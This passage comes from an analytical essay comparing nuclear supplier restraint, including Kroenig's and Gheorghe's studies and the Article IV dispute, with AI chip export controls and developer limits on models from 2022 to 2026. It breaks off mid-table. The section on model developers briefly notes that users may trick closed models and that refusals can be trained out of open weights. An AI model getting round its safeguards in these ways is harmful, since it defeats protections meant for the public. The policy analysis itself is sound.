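A country that gets the technology also does not necessarily build a bomb. Japan, Italy and Sweden did not make nuclear weapons, although Japan received a reprocessing plant from France and the other two developed centrifuges.

### How much foreign help matters

In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) studied every state from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as sensitive if it involved weapon design or construction, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He did not count research and power reactors. Twelve countries received sensitive help.

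Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After accounting for differences in wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear-armed states, and several other factors, he found that a country that had received sensitive help was about eight times as likely to acquire weapons as one that had not. For example, a country with a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year without help would have a chance of about 8 in 1,000 with it.

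Many of the countries in that comparison never wanted a bomb. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, help multiplied the chance of getting one by about 4.4. This comparison is more useful for judging restraint, but it includes so few cases that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a slight increase to a seventeenfold one.

He also matched countries that had received help with similar ones that had not, and found an even larger effect, more than thirteenfold. But he did not match them on any direct measure of how badly a government wanted the bomb, and governments that looked hardest for help may also have put more effort into the rest of their programmes. Limiting the study to countries with programmes only partly solves this problem, because it treats half-hearted and determined programmes the same.

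Kroenig's measure also treats very different kinds of help alike. Brazil counts as a recipient because of its agreement with West Germany, although the enrichment process it bought never proved commercially viable. Pakistan counts from 1974, the year of the French contract, although France later cancelled the plant. China then gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, which were worth much more. Kroenig's finding still held, however, when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

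Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, had argued that a state without practical experience would struggle to make a bomb even with imported equipment. Kroenig answered that suppliers can pass on experience as well as equipment. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working.

Kroenig measured the effect of help, not whether the London Guidelines reduced it, but his list of recipients offers some evidence on that question. The new recipients after 1980 were Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea, and all their help came from China or Pakistan, neither of which then belonged to the suppliers' group. McGoldrick writes that since the 1970s no member has transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state that did not already have such plants. Kroenig's list includes a possible exception, French help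 with reprocessing for Egypt in 1980, although elsewhere he says Egypt failed to find a supplier. Members seem to have held back, but suppliers outside the group partly replaced them.

### Did less competition slow the spread?

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Eliza Gheorghe (2019) tries to connect the suppliers' rules to the number of nuclear-armed states. She argues that buyers get better technology on looser terms when many suppliers compete. Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers, but this is harder when there are several great powers or when their rivalry is intense.

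Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives. She then compared three periods:

| Period | Great-power relations | New nuclear-armed states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense rivalry between two superpowers | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
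| 1991–2014 | One superpower | 1, while South Africa disarmed | 0.4 |

India exploited competition between suppliers early in its nuclear programme. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to provide a research reactor. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. India also had an agreement with France, but it got the design for its first research reactor from Britain, which gave it a better reactor and more control over it. Gheorghe adds that an American firm helped design India's reprocessing plant. Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive help, so his figures may understate the effect of foreign assistance.

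The totals for the three periods are weaker evidence than they look. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested weapons by 1952, before civil nuclear trade had really begun. Excluding those three, four states acquired weapons between 1954 and 1974, or about 1.9 a decade, compared with 1.3 in the next period. The rate still fell, but one more or one fewer nuclear-armed state would change the comparison considerably.

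Bryan Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the same trend. The NPT, nuclear-weapon-free zones and other restraints grew stronger over these decades, whatever the balance of power. Suppliers also learned from experience, especially India's test, which technologies were too dangerous to share. Gheorghe accepts that the treaty and the IAEA helped, but she considers the suppliers' group the most important of the three. In her view, sanctions and even air strikes achieve little if the target can buy another enrichment plant.

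She also overstates the group's authority. She writes that members agreed to ban enrichment and reprocessing sales after the Cold War, but the group's text asked only for "restraint" until 2011. She also writes that one member's objection stops a transfer, but the group never approved or refused individual sales, and Russia and China later sold reactors despite other members' objections. In *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe presents Iraq as a latecomer that faced disciplined suppliers, but Iraq bought a great deal of equipment from Western firms in the 1980s.

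Gheorghe's theory, unlike her rivals' explanations, predicts that as more great powers compete, suppliers will become less disciplined and weapons will spread faster. To test this, Early suggests watching for a sharp rise in enrichment and reprocessing transfers over 10 to 20 years. Gheorghe counts Saudi Arabia as the only country still trying in 2014 to acquire the means to build a bomb at short notice. An American enrichment plant there would fit her prediction, though one sale would not prove it.

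Kroenig disagrees with Gheorghe about why suppliers sell. *Exporting the Bomb* finds that a supplier's strategic position explains sensitive nuclear assistance better than its commercial interests do. For instance, a government is more willing to help a country that shares its enemies. China's help for Pakistan against India fits this explanation, and common trading rules would hardly have stopped that help. The West German sale to Brazil fits Gheorghe's account better, because Bonn wanted the orders and had little strategic reason to strengthen Brazil.

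### Could buyers build centrifuges without help?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp doubts that technology controls can work for much longer, if they still work at all. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies, and concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match.

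Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a real barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, tools that had been among the most advanced in the world were ordinary, and engineers could buy them. The suppliers were writing their rules just as the technology was becoming easier to make. Kroenig's results are consistent with this, since a country's own industrial capacity raised its chance of acquiring weapons about thirtyfold, far more than foreign help did.

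Others object that countries seeking weapons have usually had foreign help, a point made in Carnegie's (2010) summary of a discussion with Kroenig and David Albright, a specialist on illicit nuclear trade. Pakistan started from URENCO's designs, and Iran, Libya and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Kemp could answer that these countries took help because it was available, not because they needed it. But copying a working centrifuge may still save years for a government that could eventually build one alone, so his evidence does not show that suppliers' refusals caused no delay.

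Kemp also concedes that a government must be able to run a research programme. Libya's could not, and Iraq's possibly could not. In such countries, he says, restrictions on technology can make the internal problems worse. Export controls may therefore work better against badly organised governments than against capable ones such as Brazil's.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins praised Kemp's research but doubted that one article would settle whether governments should concentrate on technology or on the reasons states want weapons. Governments can do both, but Kemp is right that restricting technology does not address why states want weapons.

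### Six buyers

No country's programme ran twice, once with the refused goods and once without them, so estimates of delay are guesses. The last column therefore gives the dates and forecasts that bear on it:

| Country | What suppliers refused or withdrew | What replaced it | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant | Centrifuges from URENCO designs, and Chinese help | Centrifuges worked by 1978; Kroenig dates the first weapon to 1990 |
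| South Korea | French reprocessing plant | Small enrichment experiments | American analysts had thought a weapon possible within ten years; the effort ended by 1981 |
| Brazil | URENCO centrifuges | West German nozzle process, then the navy's own centrifuges | No weapon before Brazil gave up its secret programme |
| Argentina | Supplies from countries that required full-scope safeguards | A West German reactor, and an enrichment plant of its own, announced in 1983 | No weapon before it accepted full inspection in the 1990s |
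| Iraq | Gas-cooled reactor suited to making weapons plutonium | French research reactor, then industrial equipment for secret enrichment | Still no weapon in 1991, after an Israeli air strike and several failed enrichment methods |
| India | Canadian cooperation, then American fuel | Its own engineers, and French fuel | None visible; it had already tested a device |

American diplomacy did more than the London Guidelines to stop the reprocessing sales to Pakistan and South Korea. According to Gheorghe, France promised Washington it would withdraw from the Korean sale if it received compensation, and Canada also threatened to withhold reactors. The suppliers' talks probably made France more willing to cooperate, but the Korean case is better evidence of American influence over an ally than of the guidelines' effectiveness.

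It is harder to show that supplier restraint delayed Pakistan's bomb. In early 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto asked Pakistan's scientists for a bomb within three years, and by Kroenig's dating they took about eighteen. Losing the French plant may explain some of the difference, but so may Bhutto's unrealistic deadline, the difficulty of running centrifuges, and Pakistan's decision not to test earlier.

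A delay is most valuable when the government might change its mind in the meantime. Suppose a refusal delays Veltania, the hypothetical buyer, by five years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that its leaders will abandon the bomb, the chance that they do so during the delay is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the yearly chance is only 2 percent, the figure falls to about 10 percent. Pakistan, with a larger and hostile neighbour that had tested a nuclear device, was closer to the second case.

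Argentina and Brazil were closer to the first. Export controls did not cause their return to democracy, but the controls may have kept the two military governments from acquiring nuclear weapons before then. A stronger conclusion would require knowing how hard each government was trying to get them.

Refusal could also make a programme harder to monitor, as it did with the Brazilian navy's centrifuges. Kemp stresses that secret centrifuge plants are very difficult to detect. Suppliers therefore had to weigh slowing a buyer's programme against losing inspections of it. They gained less from refusing when the buyer's own engineers were more capable.

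### The dispute over Article IV

Restricting exports also lost the suppliers goodwill among their customers. Developing countries complained that a closed group had written the rules for a trade in which they also had rights. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons and opened all their plants to inspectors believed they had already earned the "fullest possible" exchange promised in Article IV of the NPT.

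The 1978 guidelines gave NPT members a particularly good reason to complain. The guidelines asked suppliers to show the same "restraint" in selling a reprocessing plant to an NPT member as to a country that had refused to join the treaty and could keep some of its plants closed to inspectors.

At the treaty's second review conference, in Geneva in August and September 1980, developing states objected to export conditions that suppliers had added without consulting them. The conference ended without an agreed final declaration, though the dispute over nuclear disarmament contributed more to that failure than the one over exports.

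That June the IAEA's board had created a Committee on Assurances of Supply, where buyers and sellers could negotiate. Buyers wanted assurance that a supplier would not change its terms after they had built a reactor around its fuel, as India believed the United States had done at Tarapur. Suppliers wanted any promise of reliable supply to include conditions against proliferation. The committee was open to all IAEA members, which addressed one complaint about the London talks, but it stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on a set of principles.

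The suppliers answered that Article IV does not create an unlimited right. It protects peaceful use "in conformity with" the articles that forbid helping others to make weapons or seeking such help, and it does not oblige any particular government to sell an enrichment plant. They added that trade depends on confidence, because one diverted shipment could lead parliaments to stop exports to everyone, as Canada's reaction to India's test had shown.

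This answer is convincing as a reading of the treaty, since "fullest possible" leaves a supplier some judgement, but it does not address the complaint about who made the rules. Buyers had no vote on them, and the suppliers decided for themselves which exports were too risky. Some suppliers had nuclear weapons and were doing little to disarm.

The requirement for full-scope safeguards, adopted in 1992, removed part of the grievance, because countries outside the treaty could no longer expect easier terms than members. The 2008 exemption for India revived the grievance. McGoldrick, who generally supports the group, writes that sales to India and Pakistan "made a mockery of Article IV".

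Such resentment also makes it harder to improve the rules. At the 2010 review conference, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, opposed making the additional protocol the standard for inspections. McGoldrick thinks American attempts to limit enrichment to countries that already had it worsened the Nuclear Suppliers Group's image as a cartel.

### Was it a cartel?

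Economists normally use "cartel" for sellers that try to earn more by agreeing to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, for example, sets production targets. The nuclear suppliers did not agree on prices for reactors or fuel, and they did not divide the market. France, West Germany and the United States went on competing for the same orders.

The suppliers fixed the conditions of sale. This can still harm a buyer, because it must accept inspections and the supplier's consent rights, and common rules keep it from getting better terms elsewhere. The no-undercut rule for dual-use goods also resembles the way a cartel discourages cheating, since a member must consult whoever refused a sale before making it. Gheorghe uses "cartel" in this broader sense, for a group that stops buyers from playing one seller off against another.

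For reactors, then, the group was closer to an association that sets common safety standards. The charge fits enrichment and reprocessing better, because there the members did restrict supply. Some also stood to gain, as France did from reprocessing its customers' fuel. Concern about weapons was still the main reason for the restriction, since the United States pressed for it while its own enrichment plants could not take new orders. But a buyer could not tell from a refusal whether the supplier wanted to prevent the spread of weapons or protect its own fuel business.

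## Export restraint on AI chips and models since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips used to train and run AI models, applying the kind of controls that suppliers had long used for nuclear goods. It acted alone at first, mainly to keep the chips from China. The Netherlands and Japan then restricted sales of chipmaking machines, but the United States has repeatedly changed its own chip rules and by December 2026 was preparing to do so again. Controls on AI models are much weaker, and most have been set by the companies that develop the models.

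### Who supplies AI compute

Compute, the processing power behind AI, comes from a long chain of companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the advanced chips, and its American rival AMD designs others. Neither owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it running.

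Foundries print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it.

| Stage | Main firms | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
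| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, so the Dutch government could in principle stop a country from building a leading foundry by blocking ASML's exports to it. But this would not stop the country from buying finished chips.

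### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Exporting it to China therefore required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

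Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But Nvidia could satisfy the rule by slowing the links without changing the processor. It sold China a version called the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip now needed a licence if its score reached 4,800, whatever its link speed. The rule also counted performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop firms from avoiding the limit by selling many small chips for buyers to combine. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for a second set of limits. This was about 15 percent of the score of Nvidia's leading H100, but the H20 had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished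 model than for training one.

Chip designers can make products that fall just below a threshold, so BIS has to keep revising it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that officials planned updates at least once a year. Companies told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the first rule. The agency disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also rejected requests for longer notice, because Chinese buyers could have used a six-month delay to stockpile equipment.

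### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control exports of Nvidia's chips from Taiwan to China even if the chips never pass through the United States, which an ordinary export rule might not cover. The rule applies American licensing to certain goods made abroad if their makers used particular American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from that technology.

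Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan using some American tools, and a Chinese firm orders it. No American company is a party to the sale, but the chip still needs an American licence if it exceeds the thresholds. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools and design software, so the rule covers most makers of advanced chips. A foundry that ignored it would risk losing the equipment it needs to operate.

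In 2023 the United States extended this reach to destinations beyond China, including countries in the Middle East, and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad. In December 2024 it added two more foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. South Korean memory makers thus became subject to American restrictions.

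Under the 2022 controls, companies needed no new licence to disclose the controlled technology to Chinese citizens working outside China, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*.

### The Netherlands and Japan join in 2023

American makers of chipmaking equipment lost Chinese orders as soon as the US imposed export controls in October 2022. If their Dutch and Japanese competitors, ASML and Tokyo Electron, had taken those orders, the controls would have moved business abroad without holding China back much. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on restricting exports of the equipment, but they did not publish its terms.

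Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It had already kept the newer extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by withholding a licence. Neither government named China in its rules, and each kept the power to decide on its own firms' exports.

The arrangement left ASML with a large business selling older machines to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. Dutch and American interests therefore still differ over which machines to restrict and whether ASML's engineers may repair those it has already sold.

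### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace country-by-country additions with a system for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* divided countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Few limits |
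| Second | Most other countries | National limits, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, with more for approved data centres |
| Third | China and other states under American arms embargoes | Licences normally refused |

The second tier made it harder for Chinese firms to obtain chips through third countries. It also gave Washington influence over where companies built the largest data centres. But it limited chip exports to countries that had done nothing wrong, including Switzerland and Poland, a NATO ally.

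The framework also introduced the first American export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent efficiency would need 100 days to perform that many. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

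Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, which industry and allied governments had protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The administration promised a replacement but left the framework in the regulations for another 18 months. The framework had moved some older restrictions elsewhere in the regulations, and companies asked whether those restrictions still applied. BIS had to issue guidance explaining that firms with Chinese headquarters still needed licences, which Holland & Knight (2026) summarised that June.

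The delay also had practical effects. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* reports that data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

American policy on direct sales changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits. Three months later it told Nvidia it could resume them (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. In return, the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times).

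A government that takes a share of export revenue has a financial reason to approve the exports it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The arrangement also suggested to allies that Washington might trade away controls it was asking them to keep.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. To qualify for a license, exports must not delay American customers' orders, and a maker can ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also check its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

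By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3,444,160 requested, or about a quarter, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The approvals show what Washington was willing to allow, but how many of the approved chips reached China is unknown. China at first blocked the imports, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that there had been very few deliveries.

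The Commerce Department also drafted a new rule for licensing chip exports worldwide but dropped it. Companies still had no settled replacement for the Diffusion Framework.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not possess by renting computing time from a data centre abroad and sending its data and instructions over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that selling such a service was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

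The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed this position for large amounts of compute. From 19 November, an exporter needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed states with computing power whose total processing score is above 12 million. That is roughly 750 H100s or H200s, at about 15,800 each, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same conversion. Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

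If a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, their total score is about 158 million, far over the limit. If the developer instead rents 500 chips at each of 20 sites, every site is below the limit, but the rule adds the sites together if they are networked to work as one. Sites that are not networked this way could still fall outside the rule. They would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but the developer could use them to run finished models for customers.

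The new rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered buyers there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval. It warns of immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers, because designers from Israel cannot qualify for the easier treatment at foundries that those from some other places can.

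The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. It also questions the rule's legal basis, since BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently thinking it lacked that power.

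BIS now says that an older restriction already covered a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese, and has invited companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". Companies had good reason to read the restriction more narrowly, given what BIS had told them about computing services.

### Congress in December 2026

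Congress was by then close to writing its own restrictions. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
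- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose controls on foreign firms directly.

Lawmakers softened the Match Act slightly, so that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service restricted machines in China, but only with American permission. The threat of direct controls gives the Netherlands and Japan a reason to agree, though it also shows that Washington may overrule them if they do not. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented compute.

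China had objected to the three bills in July, calling the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia had opposed mandatory tracking, and its industry group had called the technology untested. Nvidia's position weakened in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for possible diversion of chips to China. Nvidia has since said it will require certain foreign cloud companies to run its tracking software. It has also stopped selling the H200 to China.

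One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, since the time covers the trip in both directions. If the computer were in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply would rule out China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delay.

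### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, but the number is much less certain. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips, more than BIS had approved for direct sale by May 2026.

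Criminal cases account for far less than the SemiAnalysis figure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be at most about 60,000 chips. Prosecutors find only some smuggling, so the SemiAnalysis figure could still be right, but it comes from one firm and is only an estimate.

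Smuggling on that scale would mean the controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, though they may still have raised the chips' price and made it harder to assemble large, reliable clusters. The remote-access rule has had a more visible commercial effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

China can also make its own chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved exports of more than four times that many American chips in about five months.

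Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market where it can grow and improve. He has a point, because Huawei's customers would otherwise have less reason to accept weaker chips. But China's initial block on H200 imports suggests that its government wanted to protect Huawei anyway. The argument also applies less to chipmaking machines, because Chinese firms are further behind in building them and controls on them limit how many chips Huawei can obtain.

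### Restraint by model developers

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can limit how customers use the model. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but don't get a copy of the model. The company can refuse some requests, check who is asking, and close an account or tighten the rules after release.

OpenAI used this control in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it judged capable enough at hacking to need special limits. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. Security teams could then find weaknesses before most attackers had the same help. These limits depend on OpenAI's judgement, on users failing to trick the model, and on nobody stealing the weights. A competitor can also release a similar model without such limits.

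Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model, and companies can run it without sending their data to a supplier. But if the developer later removes the file from its website, existing copies still work, and the people who have them can pass them on. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit a second.

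Published models often refuse harmful requests too, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals by training the model further. The developer cannot detect this or correct the altered copies. The developer can forbid misuse in the licence, but a criminal or a hostile government would ignore it.

How long a company's limits remain useful therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and others measure this lag, usually by counting the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model equalling it. If the lag were six months, limits like those on Astra would give defenders about six months to repair their systems before anyone could download a comparable model.

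The lag is weaker evidence about chip controls. A short lag could mean that Chinese developers had smuggled or rented enough compute. It could also mean that they had found training methods that needed less compute, or had trained their models on the answers of American models. The lag is also poor evidence of how many customers a developer can serve, which depends on how many chips it has.

The Diffusion Framework's control on model weights exempted published models and any closed model less capable than the best published one, since buyers could already get a better model. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have removed some closed models from the control. BIS never enforced the control and repealed it in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened access to AI chips.

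## Whether AI suppliers could form a similar group

Several researchers have proposed that the supplier governments agree on chip rules, instead of leaving the United States to write them alone. Two proposals from 2024 draw directly on nuclear arrangements, and both would restrict who can buy chips and require buyers to accept conditions.

### The proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement as a non-proliferation treaty for chips. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards of an International AI Agency, a new body modelled on the IAEA. A country that lost access could regain it by complying with those standards. Belfield thinks only a few supplier governments would need to take an active part.

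He would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Each chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Auditors check at random whether chips are where the registry places them. The last recorded holder answers for any that are missing.
3. Makers build controls into the chips. A chip might, for example, slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed approval.
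4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

The first three phases would mainly improve enforcement of existing export controls. Only the fourth would make a country's AI regulation a condition of supply. The registry has a nuclear precedent. States with an additional protocol report certain transfers to the IAEA, and the list of those transfers was based on the suppliers' equipment list, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

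*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, proposes a group of countries that would regulate their own developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Members would share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise gain little, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, wants the likely recipients to help draft the terms from the start, a role that buyers of nuclear technology did not have in London.

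| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, then other countries that comply | The United States and democratic allies, then most states that accept the terms |
| Controlled goods | Advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them | The same, and possibly cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models |
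| What buyers accept | Regulation of frontier AI, monitoring by the agency, and chip tracking | Common safety standards, protection of model weights, and inspection or review by other members |
| What buyers get | Continued access to new chips | Access to chips and models, with help such as subsidised use, computing capacity or cash |

Later proposals are narrower. The Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* calls for an American-led export control regime for chipmaking machines, aimed at China's production of advanced and older chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the United States keep some system of country tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips to bargain with undecided countries. These measures would remain American policy, even if allies influenced them.

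The State Department has also started Pax Silica, an initiative with allies to secure the chip supply chain. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led framework, apparently this one, within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Countries that cooperate to secure their own supplies might later agree on what to refuse others, but that is a harder commitment. When Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica at a briefing, he also defended some Nvidia sales to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

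### Nuclear goods, chips and model weights compared

Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer firms make them. He writes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 makers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. He cites "Doyle 2019" for the nuclear figure but leaves it out of his reference list. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), has the full reference, which is to a 480-page handbook on nuclear safeguards edited by James Doyle. Neither paper gives a page or chapter.

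The two papers therefore repeat the same count, and such counts are rough. A similar table, King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016), gives approximate numbers for some of the goods and covers only makers outside the group.

Even if the range is right, the comparison is skewed in favour of chips because it sets industrial goods such as machine tools against the most specialised steps in chipmaking. A fairer nuclear comparison would be enrichment and reprocessing plants. Few firms could sell these in the 1970s, yet the suppliers didn't agree on criteria for selling them until 2011. Having few sellers makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it doesn't make the sellers more willing to lose sales.

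Other differences matter as much as the number of suppliers:

| | Nuclear items | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
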